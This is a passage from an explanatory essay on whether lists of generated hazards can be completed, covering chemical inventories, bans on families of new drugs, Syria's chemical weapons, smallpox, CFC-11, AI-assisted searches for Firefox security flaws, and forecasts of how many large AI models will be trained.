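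Wang's team counted more than 350,000 registered chemicals and mixtures, almost three times earlier estimates. Much of the increase in the count came from looking in more places. Earlier counts had concentrated on North America and western Europe, while Wang's team included China, which accounts for about 37% of world production, according to Chemistry World.

More than a third of the entries, about 120,000, do not clearly identify a substance. Companies claimed the identities of over 50,000 as trade secrets. The other 70,000 or so are described too vaguely to identify, often because the substance is a complex mixture, such as a fraction of crude oil whose composition varies from batch to batch.

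This fails the third condition for a finished list, that observers can tell members apart. If two countries each keep a chemical's identity secret, nobody outside can tell whether the two entries are the same chemical. If each of 50,000 secret entries matched one other secret entry in another country, there would be only 25,000 secret chemicals, and the total would fall by about 7%. The effect on the count is modest, but secrecy also means that a scientist who finds an unknown compound in a river cannot look it up if its entry has no public name.

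Entries for chemicals no longer in use could distort the total more. If half of the 350,000 chemicals registered worldwide were out of use, as in the United States, about 175,000 would be in production. Including chemicals from countries with no public inventory would raise that number, so 350,000 is best read as the number of registrations after obvious duplicates are removed.

Lawmakers can change what companies may keep secret. The 2016 American reform put a ten-year limit on many confidentiality claims, and the first began to expire in June 2026 unless companies renewed them with fresh evidence, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for March 2026* (2026).

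### Does production outrun assessment?

Some researchers think that no inventory or review system can keep up. They use the idea of planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on how far people can disturb the Earth's natural systems without serious danger. One boundary covers "novel entities", which include synthetic chemicals and plastics. Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* that humanity has already crossed this boundary, because production and releases are growing faster than societies can assess and monitor them. They recommend producing and releasing less.

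Jan Kunnas disputed this in the same journal, in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities"* (2022), and Persson and colleagues published a reply.

The claim ties a boundary for the Earth to the capacity to assess chemicals, which depends on budgets and laboratories rather than on the state of the Earth. If governments hired ten times as many toxicologists, the gap would shrink even if the chemicals in the environment stayed the same. The number of chemicals is also a poor measure of harm, since a single persistent poison can do more damage than a thousand compounds that break down in a day.

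In the United States, assessment of new chemicals is slow but roughly keeps up with arrivals, at least for those that go through full review. EPA completed 216 reviews of new chemicals in fiscal 2024, when companies filed 192 notices. Yearly notices had fallen by more than half from 450 in fiscal 2017. Older chemicals are the larger problem, because tens of thousands went on sale before anyone had to review them.

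Persson's team could fairly answer that one country's notices are a poor measure of world production, and that the tonnage of chemicals already approved also matters. Their best argument is that many synthetic substances remain in the environment for a long time, so even a correct assessment comes too late if the substance has already been released. This favours reviewing substances before production over compiling an inventory afterwards, whether or not the planet has a definite boundary.

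### Drugs that change because a law names them

A chemical company has little reason to alter a molecule because it is on an inventory. In the United States, a listed chemical is easier to sell than a new one. But when a list determines which drugs are illegal, drug makers have a reason to alter a listed molecule, since the new version may not be covered.

New psychoactive substances are drugs sold for their effects on the mind and not covered by international drug treaties when the drugs first appeared. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) runs an early warning system for them. When police, customs or hospital laboratories identify an unfamiliar drug, their government notifies the agency, which alerts other countries. Unlike states that declare their chemical weapons to inspectors, the makers of these drugs report nothing, so the system can include only drugs that someone has seized, tested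 or found in a patient.

At the end of 2025 the agency was monitoring 1,050 such substances, 50 of which had first appeared in Europe that year, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). Laboratories detected only about 400 of the previously reported ones during 2024. Roughly 60% of the list therefore went undetected that year, though some of those substances may still have been on sale in small amounts.

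Hexahydrocannabinol, or HHC, shows how sellers replace a controlled drug with a chemically similar one. It is a semi-synthetic cannabinoid, which means chemists make it by modifying compounds from the cannabis plant, and sellers marketed it as a legal alternative to cannabis. European laboratories first identified it in 2022. By the time HHC came under international control in December 2025, they had found 40 semi-synthetic cannabinoids, and sellers were already offering HHC acetate and HHC-P as replacements. Both keep most of the HHC molecule, but the acetate has a small group of atoms attached and HHC-P has a longer side chain.

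A law that names only HHC does not cover its variants. The entry for HHC is still correct, but sellers can stop selling HHC. This breaks the fourth condition for finishing a list, that members do not change because they are on it. More searching cannot fix this, because each discovery that leads to a ban gives makers a reason to produce another variant.

### From fentanyl variants to nitazenes

Synthetic opioids are the most dangerous of the new drugs, because the strongest are hundreds of times more potent than heroin. A few kilograms can supply very many doses, so the drugs are easy to smuggle and hard to find. Laboratories have identified 95 new opioids on the European market since 2009.

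For some years many of these were variants of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. Chemists could change any of several parts of the molecule and keep its effect. China, where many of the suppliers were, had banned individual variants by name, but in May 2019 it banned fentanyl-related substances as a family, so that a small change to the molecule would no longer get round the law.

EUDA reports that nitazenes have largely replaced fentanyl variants in Europe since 2019. Nitazenes have a different chemical skeleton from fentanyl but act on the same receptor in the brain. Pharmaceutical researchers invented them in the 1950s but never brought them to market, so drug makers could find the recipes in old scientific papers. Every new opioid that countries formally notified in 2024 was a nitazene, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Almost 90 new synthetic opioids on European market since 2009*.

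European authorities found 380 tablets containing nitazenes in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024. Many looked like prescription painkillers or sedatives, so people taking them may not have known what they contained. Reuters reports that nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before.

In July 2025 China banned nitazenes as a family too. EUDA sees preliminary signs that the ban may substantially reduce the supply to Europe. It names a third family, the orphines, as a possible replacement. Three of the seven new opioids that countries notified in 2025 were nitazenes, and three were orphines. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths after confirmed exposure to orphines.

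European authorities reported more than five kilograms of orphine powder in 2024, before China banned the whole nitazene family. That ban cannot have brought orphines onto the market, although it may help them spread. Makers may have been responding to earlier bans on individual nitazenes, preparing for a wider one, or trying a new product. Fentanyl is also still in use, and Bulgaria linked it to more than 100 deaths in 2024 and 2025.

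EUDA credits legal controls in Europe and in supplier countries with reducing the number of new substances that appear each year, particularly fentanyl variants and synthetic cannabinoids. Banning a whole chemical family seems to slow the arrival of new drugs within it while encouraging makers to look outside it. They then have to find another family that works, a way to make it and buyers who will accept it, which is harder than altering a side chain.

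Makers can also respond to a ban by moving production instead of changing the drug. After China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a family in July 2021, fewer reached Europe. But police have since dismantled laboratories in Europe, and in 2024 Dutch authorities seized more than 107 kilograms of powder containing MDMB-4en-PINACA, one of the drugs whose supply the Chinese law had cut.

### Banning names, families or effects

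A ban on named substances is the easiest kind to understand. A laboratory compares a sample with a reference to see whether the drug is on the list. Everyone knows in advance what is illegal, and researchers can work freely with related compounds. But listing a new drug is slow, so it can spread before it is banned. EUDA's scientists assessed three stimulants from the cathinone family in 2025, and EU controls followed in January 2026. By then, tonnes of one of them, 2-MMC, had already reached Europe. It differs from 3-MMC, which was already banned, only in the position of one small group of atoms on a carbon ring.

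A family ban, which lawyers call a generic control, defines a chemical skeleton and the changes chemists might make to it. If the skeleton has four places to attach a chemical group, and any of ten groups can go in each place, the family has 10⁴ = 10,000 members. One definition covers them all, including the thousands that nobody has made yet. The Netherlands adopted a generic control for cathinones in July 2025.

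Broad definitions also cover substances that nobody meant to ban. Britain's 2016 definition of synthetic cannabinoids covered many compounds that pharmaceutical researchers were using for unrelated purposes, and the government narrowed it in 2019. In the United States, scientists objected to a ban on all fentanyl-related substances because nobody had tested most of them. Some may have no opioid effect, and a few might block opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. Congress made the ban permanent in 2025 but simplified the permits researchers need.

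Such permits also affect monitoring. A forensic laboratory often needs a pure reference sample to confirm that it has found a new drug, and it may need a licence to buy or import one. If getting the licence takes months, a ban meant to keep ahead of new drugs can delay their detection.

Some countries have gone further and banned drugs by their effect. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 makes it an offence to supply almost any substance for its effect on the mind, with exceptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines, food and approved research. A chemist cannot get round this law by changing the molecule, because a variant without the effect would have no buyers.

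Courts then have to decide what counts as an effect and what falls under an exception. In 2017 two British prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because doctors also use it as an anaesthetic, which seemed to make it an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for recreation were not exempt. In 2016 the government accepted advice that the Act did not cover "poppers", inhaled drugs that widen the blood vessels, because they affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects also count. Shopkeepers who had relied on the government's advice could no longer be sure that they were acting legally, although neither the product nor the wording of the Act had changed.

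## Human-made and living hazards whose inventories were closed

Bans on drug families have slowed the arrival of new drugs without stopping it, but arrivals have stopped or nearly stopped in a few other generated populations. States agreed to give up chemical weapons and destroyed all those they had declared. Health workers broke the last natural chain of smallpox infections in 1977. Governments ended almost all production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. In 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, claimed that the security flaws in its software could also run out. These are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that nobody can finish a list of a generated population.

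### The chemical weapons that states declared

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. A state that joins must declare its chemical weapons and chemical weapons factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the stocks against the declaration, seal them and watch them being destroyed.

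Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than 90% of them in Russia and the United States. Destroying them ran years past the deadlines because dismantling old shells full of nerve agent is slow and dangerous. The stockpile did not grow during the delays, since the factories had closed. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023 at an army depot in Kentucky.

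The OPCW still inspects more than 200 ordinary chemical plants a year, because such plants can make many of the ingredients of a chemical weapon. New agents can also appear. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Members did not add Novichok agents to the convention's lists of chemicals until 2019, but using one was already illegal because the convention covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.

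Member states finished destroying all their declared weapons in 2023. That total excludes any weapons in the few states that never joined, such as North Korea, and any that a member kept back.

### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people. The United States and Russia brokered a plan that required Syria to declare its whole stockpile, as Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* recounts. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared.

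By that measure Syria's inventory was closed, yet its forces later attacked civilians with sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The sarin must have come from hidden stock or new production. Chlorine is harder to deal with because it has many lawful uses, and a cylinder of it becomes a weapon only when someone decides to use it as one.

Inspectors had doubted the declaration from the start. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues they had raised since 2014, only seven of which had been settled by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that may have been involved.

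The search sped up after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack.

Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that in June Syria corrected the old declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions. Syria regained its voting rights in the OPCW in July. In August inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions they had verified since 2014. According to ThePrint, the bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions and other equipment, so destroying them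 removed a means of delivery but no chemical agent.

The finds have continued. In late November the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members of "important progress" in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). According to the newspaper's Arabic edition, she also said that earlier that month a team had found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

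By May inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. If the same share held for the 100 or more suspect sites, a rough estimate is that about 20 would qualify. The true number could well be lower, because inspectors try to visit the most worrying places first, but it could also be higher, because the list of suspect sites may be incomplete.

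Assuming that nobody in Syria is making more chemical weapons, the stockpile is no longer growing, but it still suffers unrecorded losses. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo before inspectors could examine them. Ecologists treat a population as closed only if it has no unknown changes, so Syria's stockpile would not qualify. Assad's government also hid or destroyed records. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he does not believe "we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration".

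Inspectors in Syria made more progress in 18 months with a cooperative government than in the previous decade with a hostile one. The difference was their access to the people and papers of the old weapons programme. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 documents, and former weapons experts have given interviews. When a hazard's makers have hidden it well, records and interviews can be more useful than a wider search.

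Syria wants the exceptional measures against it to end. In November its delegation asked for a timetable to complete inspection and destruction, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. Money may run out before that work is finished. Several members, above all the United States, have paid their dues late, and Dallafior has warned that the OPCW may have to cut back its work in Syria, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports. A pause would give someone else more time to find the weapons, though it would not add to their number. Dallafior's most urgent priority is to secure the sites where this risk is greatest, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

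### How smallpox stopped spreading

Smallpox was a living hazard that constantly produced new cases, and no treaty could stop it. But it had weaknesses that influenza lacks. It infected only people, so animals could not reintroduce it. Almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and survivors were usually immune for life. The vaccine kept working because the virus changed too little to escape it.

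These weaknesses allowed health workers to end transmission without vaccinating the whole world. They looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them so that the virus could not spread. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

WHO required at least two years of active searching after a region's last known smallpox case, to be confident that none remained. The reasoning resembles a recapture calculation. Each case gives rise to the next about two weeks later, so a chain of infection lasting two years would need about 52 cases. If searchers had only a 10% chance of noticing each case, their chance of missing all 52 would be 0.9^52, or about 0.4%. Even a mediocre search can show that smallpox has gone, because the virus must keep producing visible cases to survive.

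This argument doesn't apply to laboratory stocks, because a vial in a freezer produces no cases. Dozens of laboratories held the smallpox virus in the 1970s. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox, probably after being infected from a laboratory in her building. Laboratories then destroyed or transferred their stocks, and by the mid-1980s only two authorised stores remained, one in the United States and one in Russia.

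That list was incomplete too. In July 2014 workers clearing out a storage room at a government laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox virus. The laboratory had no permission to hold them, and tests showed that virus in two of them could still grow. In this case nobody seems to have hidden anything, but the people who knew about the vials had left.

WHO still inspects the two authorised stores of smallpox virus every two years, and governments keep vaccine in reserve. Routine vaccination ended when the disease did, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine, and an escape could now spread further than it would have in 1978. The closure could be reversed even if every remaining vial were destroyed, because scientists can now synthesise viruses.

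### CFC-11 and the factories nobody had listed

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, rich countries stopped making it by 1996 and other countries by 2010, with a few exemptions. Substitutes were available, and an international fund helped poorer countries switch. Governments reported that production had fallen to almost nothing.

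In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues published measurements that contradicted those reports. The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, but much more slowly since 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

A slower decline in atmospheric CFC-11 can reveal new production. In round numbers, the atmosphere held about five million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight in the upper atmosphere broke down roughly 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. Until 2012 about 54,000 tonnes a year leaked into the air, mostly from old foam and equipment, so the total should have shrunk by 46,000 tonnes a year. An extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions a year would reduce that decline to 33,000. The measured slowdown was larger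 than this, and Montzka's team thought that changes in air circulation explained part of it.

The measurements showed that the official list of producers was incomplete, which nobody could have learned from the list itself, though they did not identify any factory. Syria's inspectors have no equivalent measurement, because a bomb in a bunker gives off nothing that an instrument can detect from a distance.

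Finding the source required different evidence. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 another group of scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. They couldn't locate the rest because large parts of the world were too far from any monitoring station.

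Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Closure had largely recovered after failing for several years, but the method has limits. Montzka's estimate of the increase was uncertain by about 5,000 tonnes a year in either direction, so a factory making a few hundred tonnes could have escaped notice. Old foam will also keep leaking for decades, and scientists will have to separate those leaks from any new production.

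### Mozilla's claim that the flaws will run out

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Programmers introduce new flaws whenever they write code, so flaws look like a typical hazard that humans keep creating. Yet Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* ends by claiming that the number of defects in Firefox is finite and that it is becoming possible to find them all.

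The claim followed two searches with AI models made by Anthropic. In early 2026 the company used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code. It sent Mozilla 112 reports, and 22 of the problems were security flaws, 14 of them serious, according to Anthropic. Mozilla fixed most of them in Firefox 148. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

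Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that month (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026), up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025 (Security Boulevard, *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month*, 2026).

| How the flaws fixed in April 2026 came to light | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Other searches by Mozilla, with AI models or older methods | 111 |
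| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla gives two reasons to think the supply of flaws in Firefox will run out. People designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it, which limits how complicated a flaw can be. Mythos Preview also found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so Mozilla doubts that later models will discover whole new kinds of flaw.

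The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a searcher about as good as the best humans will find the kinds of flaw that the best humans can find. Its results provide little evidence about flaws that are harder to see, just as trapping many animals provides little evidence about those that never enter a trap.

Firefox's history is also a reason for caution. Mozilla had fuzzed the code for years, feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashed, and outside experts had read through it by hand. The AI searches still found a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one. A third flaw could be triggered by a very small test file containing a table with more than 65,535 rows, but fuzzers had missed it for years.

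Before its first search, Anthropic tried something close to a recapture test by asking Opus 4.6 to find known flaws in old versions of Firefox. The model found a high percentage of them. Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been in the model's training data, and known flaws are probably also easier to find than unknown ones. Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws soon afterwards, so the high percentage did not mean that few remained.

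The search method changed along with the model, though, so the jump from 22 to 271 does not measure the difference between the two models. Anthropic's first search lasted two weeks. Mozilla then built its own system, which runs many searches in parallel and tests each suspected flaw automatically, and it credits both this system and the better models for the increase. Using only Opus 4.6, the system had already found many flaws that the first search missed. Some of the flaws that seem to form a deeper layer may therefore have been found by searching longer and in more places.

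Not every one of the 271 flaws gives an attacker a way to take over a computer. Mozilla rated 180 of them as highly serious, but it gives that rating to any flaw that causes certain kinds of crash, without checking whether an attack would work. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get past Firefox's layers of protection. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to build attacks from the flaws it had reported, the model succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts, and only with some of those protections switched off.

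### What later releases can show

If the supply of flaws is running out, later searches should find fewer. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (July 2026) mentions "hundreds" of flaws found with Mythos Preview but gives no monthly totals to compare with April's.

Serious flaws have continued to turn up. Mozilla credited outside researchers with several in its advisories for Firefox 152 in June 2026, Firefox 153 in July and Firefox 154 in August. Two of the August credits went to an OpenAI researcher. Mozilla's September advisory added more in a version for organisations that update less often. In July Mozilla also fixed two critical flaws for which attack code was already public, though it knew of no attacks. Christian Holler, an engineer who helped lead the AI search, had reported one of these two flaws.

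Counting the entries in these advisories would not give the number of distinct flaws. The advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries because three of them bundle many flaws, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out. Those three contain 316 flaws, including some that Mozilla found by other means. The same flaw can also appear in more than one advisory. For example, a flaw that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 154 is listed again in September for the slower-moving version.

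Duplicate reports would be a better guide. Suppose outsiders report 50 real flaws in a month and Mozilla already knows about 45 of them. If all flaws were equally easy to find, Mozilla's list would be about 90% complete. Mozilla checks incoming reports for duplicates, but its account of the project does not include a count of them. Another test would be to have each new model search the same copy of Firefox 150. Mozilla's claim would look much stronger if successive models found 60 further flaws, then 10, then two, but it would look wrong if each found hundreds.

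Mozilla says it has not found every flaw. It also warns that AI may write code too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws could become more complex at least as fast as searchers get better at finding them.

### Old code and new code

A frozen copy of Firefox may have a finite number of flaws, but Mozilla releases a new version about once a month. Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a month and searchers find half of the unknown flaws each month, so that a flaw stays unknown for two months on average. The number of unknown flaws then levels off at 20 / 0.5 = 40, however long the search continues. Mozilla plans to scan each code change as programmers submit it. If this caught 90% of new flaws before release, two a month would get through and the number of unknown flaws would level off at four.

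A 2006 study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter shows what happens to code that nobody changes. They examined 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. The versions were released over seven and a half years, and the two researchers worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. They called flaws already present in the first version "foundational".

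Researchers reported foundational flaws less and less often, as expected when people search steadily through a fixed population of flaws. But progress was slow. Half of these flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. Foundational flaws made up 62% of all the flaws reported during the study, which is about proportional to the amount of old code, still 61% of the system at the end. A falling number of reports could also mean that people were searching less, or that they had found everything their methods could detect. The 20-year-old flaw in Firefox shows that the second can happen.

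So the flaws in frozen code can be catalogued much as asteroids can, at least for a given quality of search. A better searcher will find more flaws, just as a better telescope finds more asteroids. But most software cannot stay frozen, because people want new features and other programs change around it. The alternative is to write new code with fewer flaws.

### Android's change of language

Google tried this with Android, its operating system for phones. For years, most of Android's serious flaws were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Programmers who use C and C++ have to prevent these errors themselves. Other languages, such as Rust, block most of them automatically before the program runs.

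Google left most of Android's old code alone, because rewriting it all would have taken far too long, and wrote a growing share of new code in safer languages. It reports that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and from 76% of all its flaws to 24%. The fall in the number matters more, since the share can drop just because other kinds of flaw become more common.

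The total fell so far, even though most of the old code was still there, because people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code and programmers add fewer new ones. Suppose programmers add 100 memory flaws a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average. About 250 are then present at any time. If programmers stop adding them, about 34 of the 250 remain after five years (e^(−5/2.5), or 14%). Google did not stop completely, but it reports a drop of similar size.

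In 2025 Google reported that it had found one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that can hardly explain a difference of several thousand times. The comparison leaves out logic errors, such as forgetting to check a password, which Rust does not prevent.

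Mozilla has closed off one kind of attack in a similar way. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's protections by tampering with certain shared objects in its most trusted process. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of repairing each case. Its engineers later found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs of the AI searches, and all had failed.

For software, safer production can therefore do much of what a ban did for chemical weapons, though both still require checking. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections where they need direct control of memory. The one flaw that Google found was in such code, and its engineers caught it before release.

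## AI models: what counts as one, and how many arrive each year

Mozilla can usually tell one security flaw from another because each is in a particular piece of code. The AI models that found so many of those flaws are harder to tell apart, because a single training run can lead to hundreds of related models. Anyone counting the models that arrive each year must first decide which of them to include.

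### How one training run becomes a family

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to text. These numbers start out random. During a training run, thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next word. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

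A base model is rarely the only result:

- Developers save copies of the parameters during the run. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that has had less training.
- Developers train the base model further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. This is fine-tuning, and it can turn a base model into a chatbot or a coding assistant. It usually takes far less computing than the original run, so outsiders can do it too if they have the parameters.
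- Developers use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. The smaller model is cheaper to run and keeps part of the larger one's ability.
- Programmers connect a model to tools such as a web browser and let it work through a task in many steps. The result is an agent. Its parameters are unchanged, but it can do things that the model alone can't.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of a model called V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it published R1, which it had made by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. At the end of that month, the size of the family depended on the definition of a model:

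| What counts as one model | Number in the family |
| --- | --- |
| A new training run | 1 |
| A set of parameters that DeepSeek published | 10 |
| A model that anyone derived from R1 and shared | more than 500 |

The first definition comes from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. The ten sets of parameters were V3 before and after fine-tuning, R1 and its experimental forerunner, and six smaller models distilled from R1. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing website Hugging Face, gave the last figure about a week after R1 appeared.

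The six distilled models are hard to assign to a single family. DeepSeek made them by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers, so each got its original parameters from one model and its additional training data from another.

DeepSeek also kept extending V3. Epoch AI estimates that the March 2025 version took 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and that V3.2, released in December, took 4.2 × 10²⁴, about 27% more. No technical threshold determines how much extra training makes a new model. DeepSeek publishes papers on how it built each version, so outsiders can follow the sequence. OpenAI has given no comparable account of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so outsiders cannot tell whether they came from one training run or three.

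Counting training runs gives the shortest list, but it would put a chatbot that refuses to help with a crime in the same entry as a copy that someone has fine-tuned to stop refusing. The Edinburgh catalogue's single entry for influenza A has the same weakness. Counting every derived model would separate the two chatbots, but nobody could keep such a list up to date.

According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, when a model family has many checkpoints or sizes, the staff prefer the version that took the most computing and add others if they are notable in their own right. Epoch's database held 3,545 models in June 2026, a total that depends partly on the staff's judgement about which related versions matter.

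### Counting large training runs

Governments have mostly avoided this problem by concentrating on very large training runs. They measure a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training run therefore took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

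The European Union uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In January 2025 the United States adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for an export rule it has since dropped. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. Epoch thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not be sure. If all 22 were above it, the list of 33 was 60% complete.

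Epoch rated its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33, because many developers disclose too little for the simple calculation. For some of the others, Epoch estimates training compute from test results. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known, showing how scores rise with compute, and finds the amount that would explain the new model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on seven models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and two put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10²⁴.

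The list may also count one run twice. Epoch's rule excludes later releases built on the same run, but the 33 include both GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the two entries share a training run.

### Two forecasts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models developers will have released above several thresholds by the end of 2028. Their method has five steps:

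1. They project the total computing available for AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while an analysis of chip supply and its use suggested 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which gives (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4, or about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assume that developers will spend 40% of this on training the models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
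3. They assume that the largest model of each year takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, in proportions that held from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%, and those in the next size class down get about 9%.
5. They add imaginary models to each size class until these have used up its compute, then count the models above the threshold. They repeat this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

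The median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148. In the median forecast, the number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP per year rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within the predicted range. But they had fitted the method to data from the same years, which weakens this evidence. The year 2024 is a better test because they left it out of the fitting. The method gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of 2024's largest model to its real value.

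Epoch AI made its own forecast a month later. It first projects the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, the chips' efficiency and the length of the run. In the median scenario, that size grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then assumes that the number of notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, grows by 18% a year, and it distributes these models across smaller sizes in roughly the historical pattern.

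| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of | Kumar and Manning, median (90% range) | Epoch AI, median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2027 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2028 | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2029 | 81 (45–148) | not given |
| 2030 | not forecast | 235 |

The forecasts are close until 2027, and then Epoch's is about a year ahead. Their agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right, because both rely on Epoch's records of notable models. Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many compete.

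Early signs fit Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the lower threshold, which is about 45 models by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced roughly two models a month above 10²⁵ FLOP during 2024. At that pace, the total would have risen from 33 in mid-2025 to about 45 by the end of the year.

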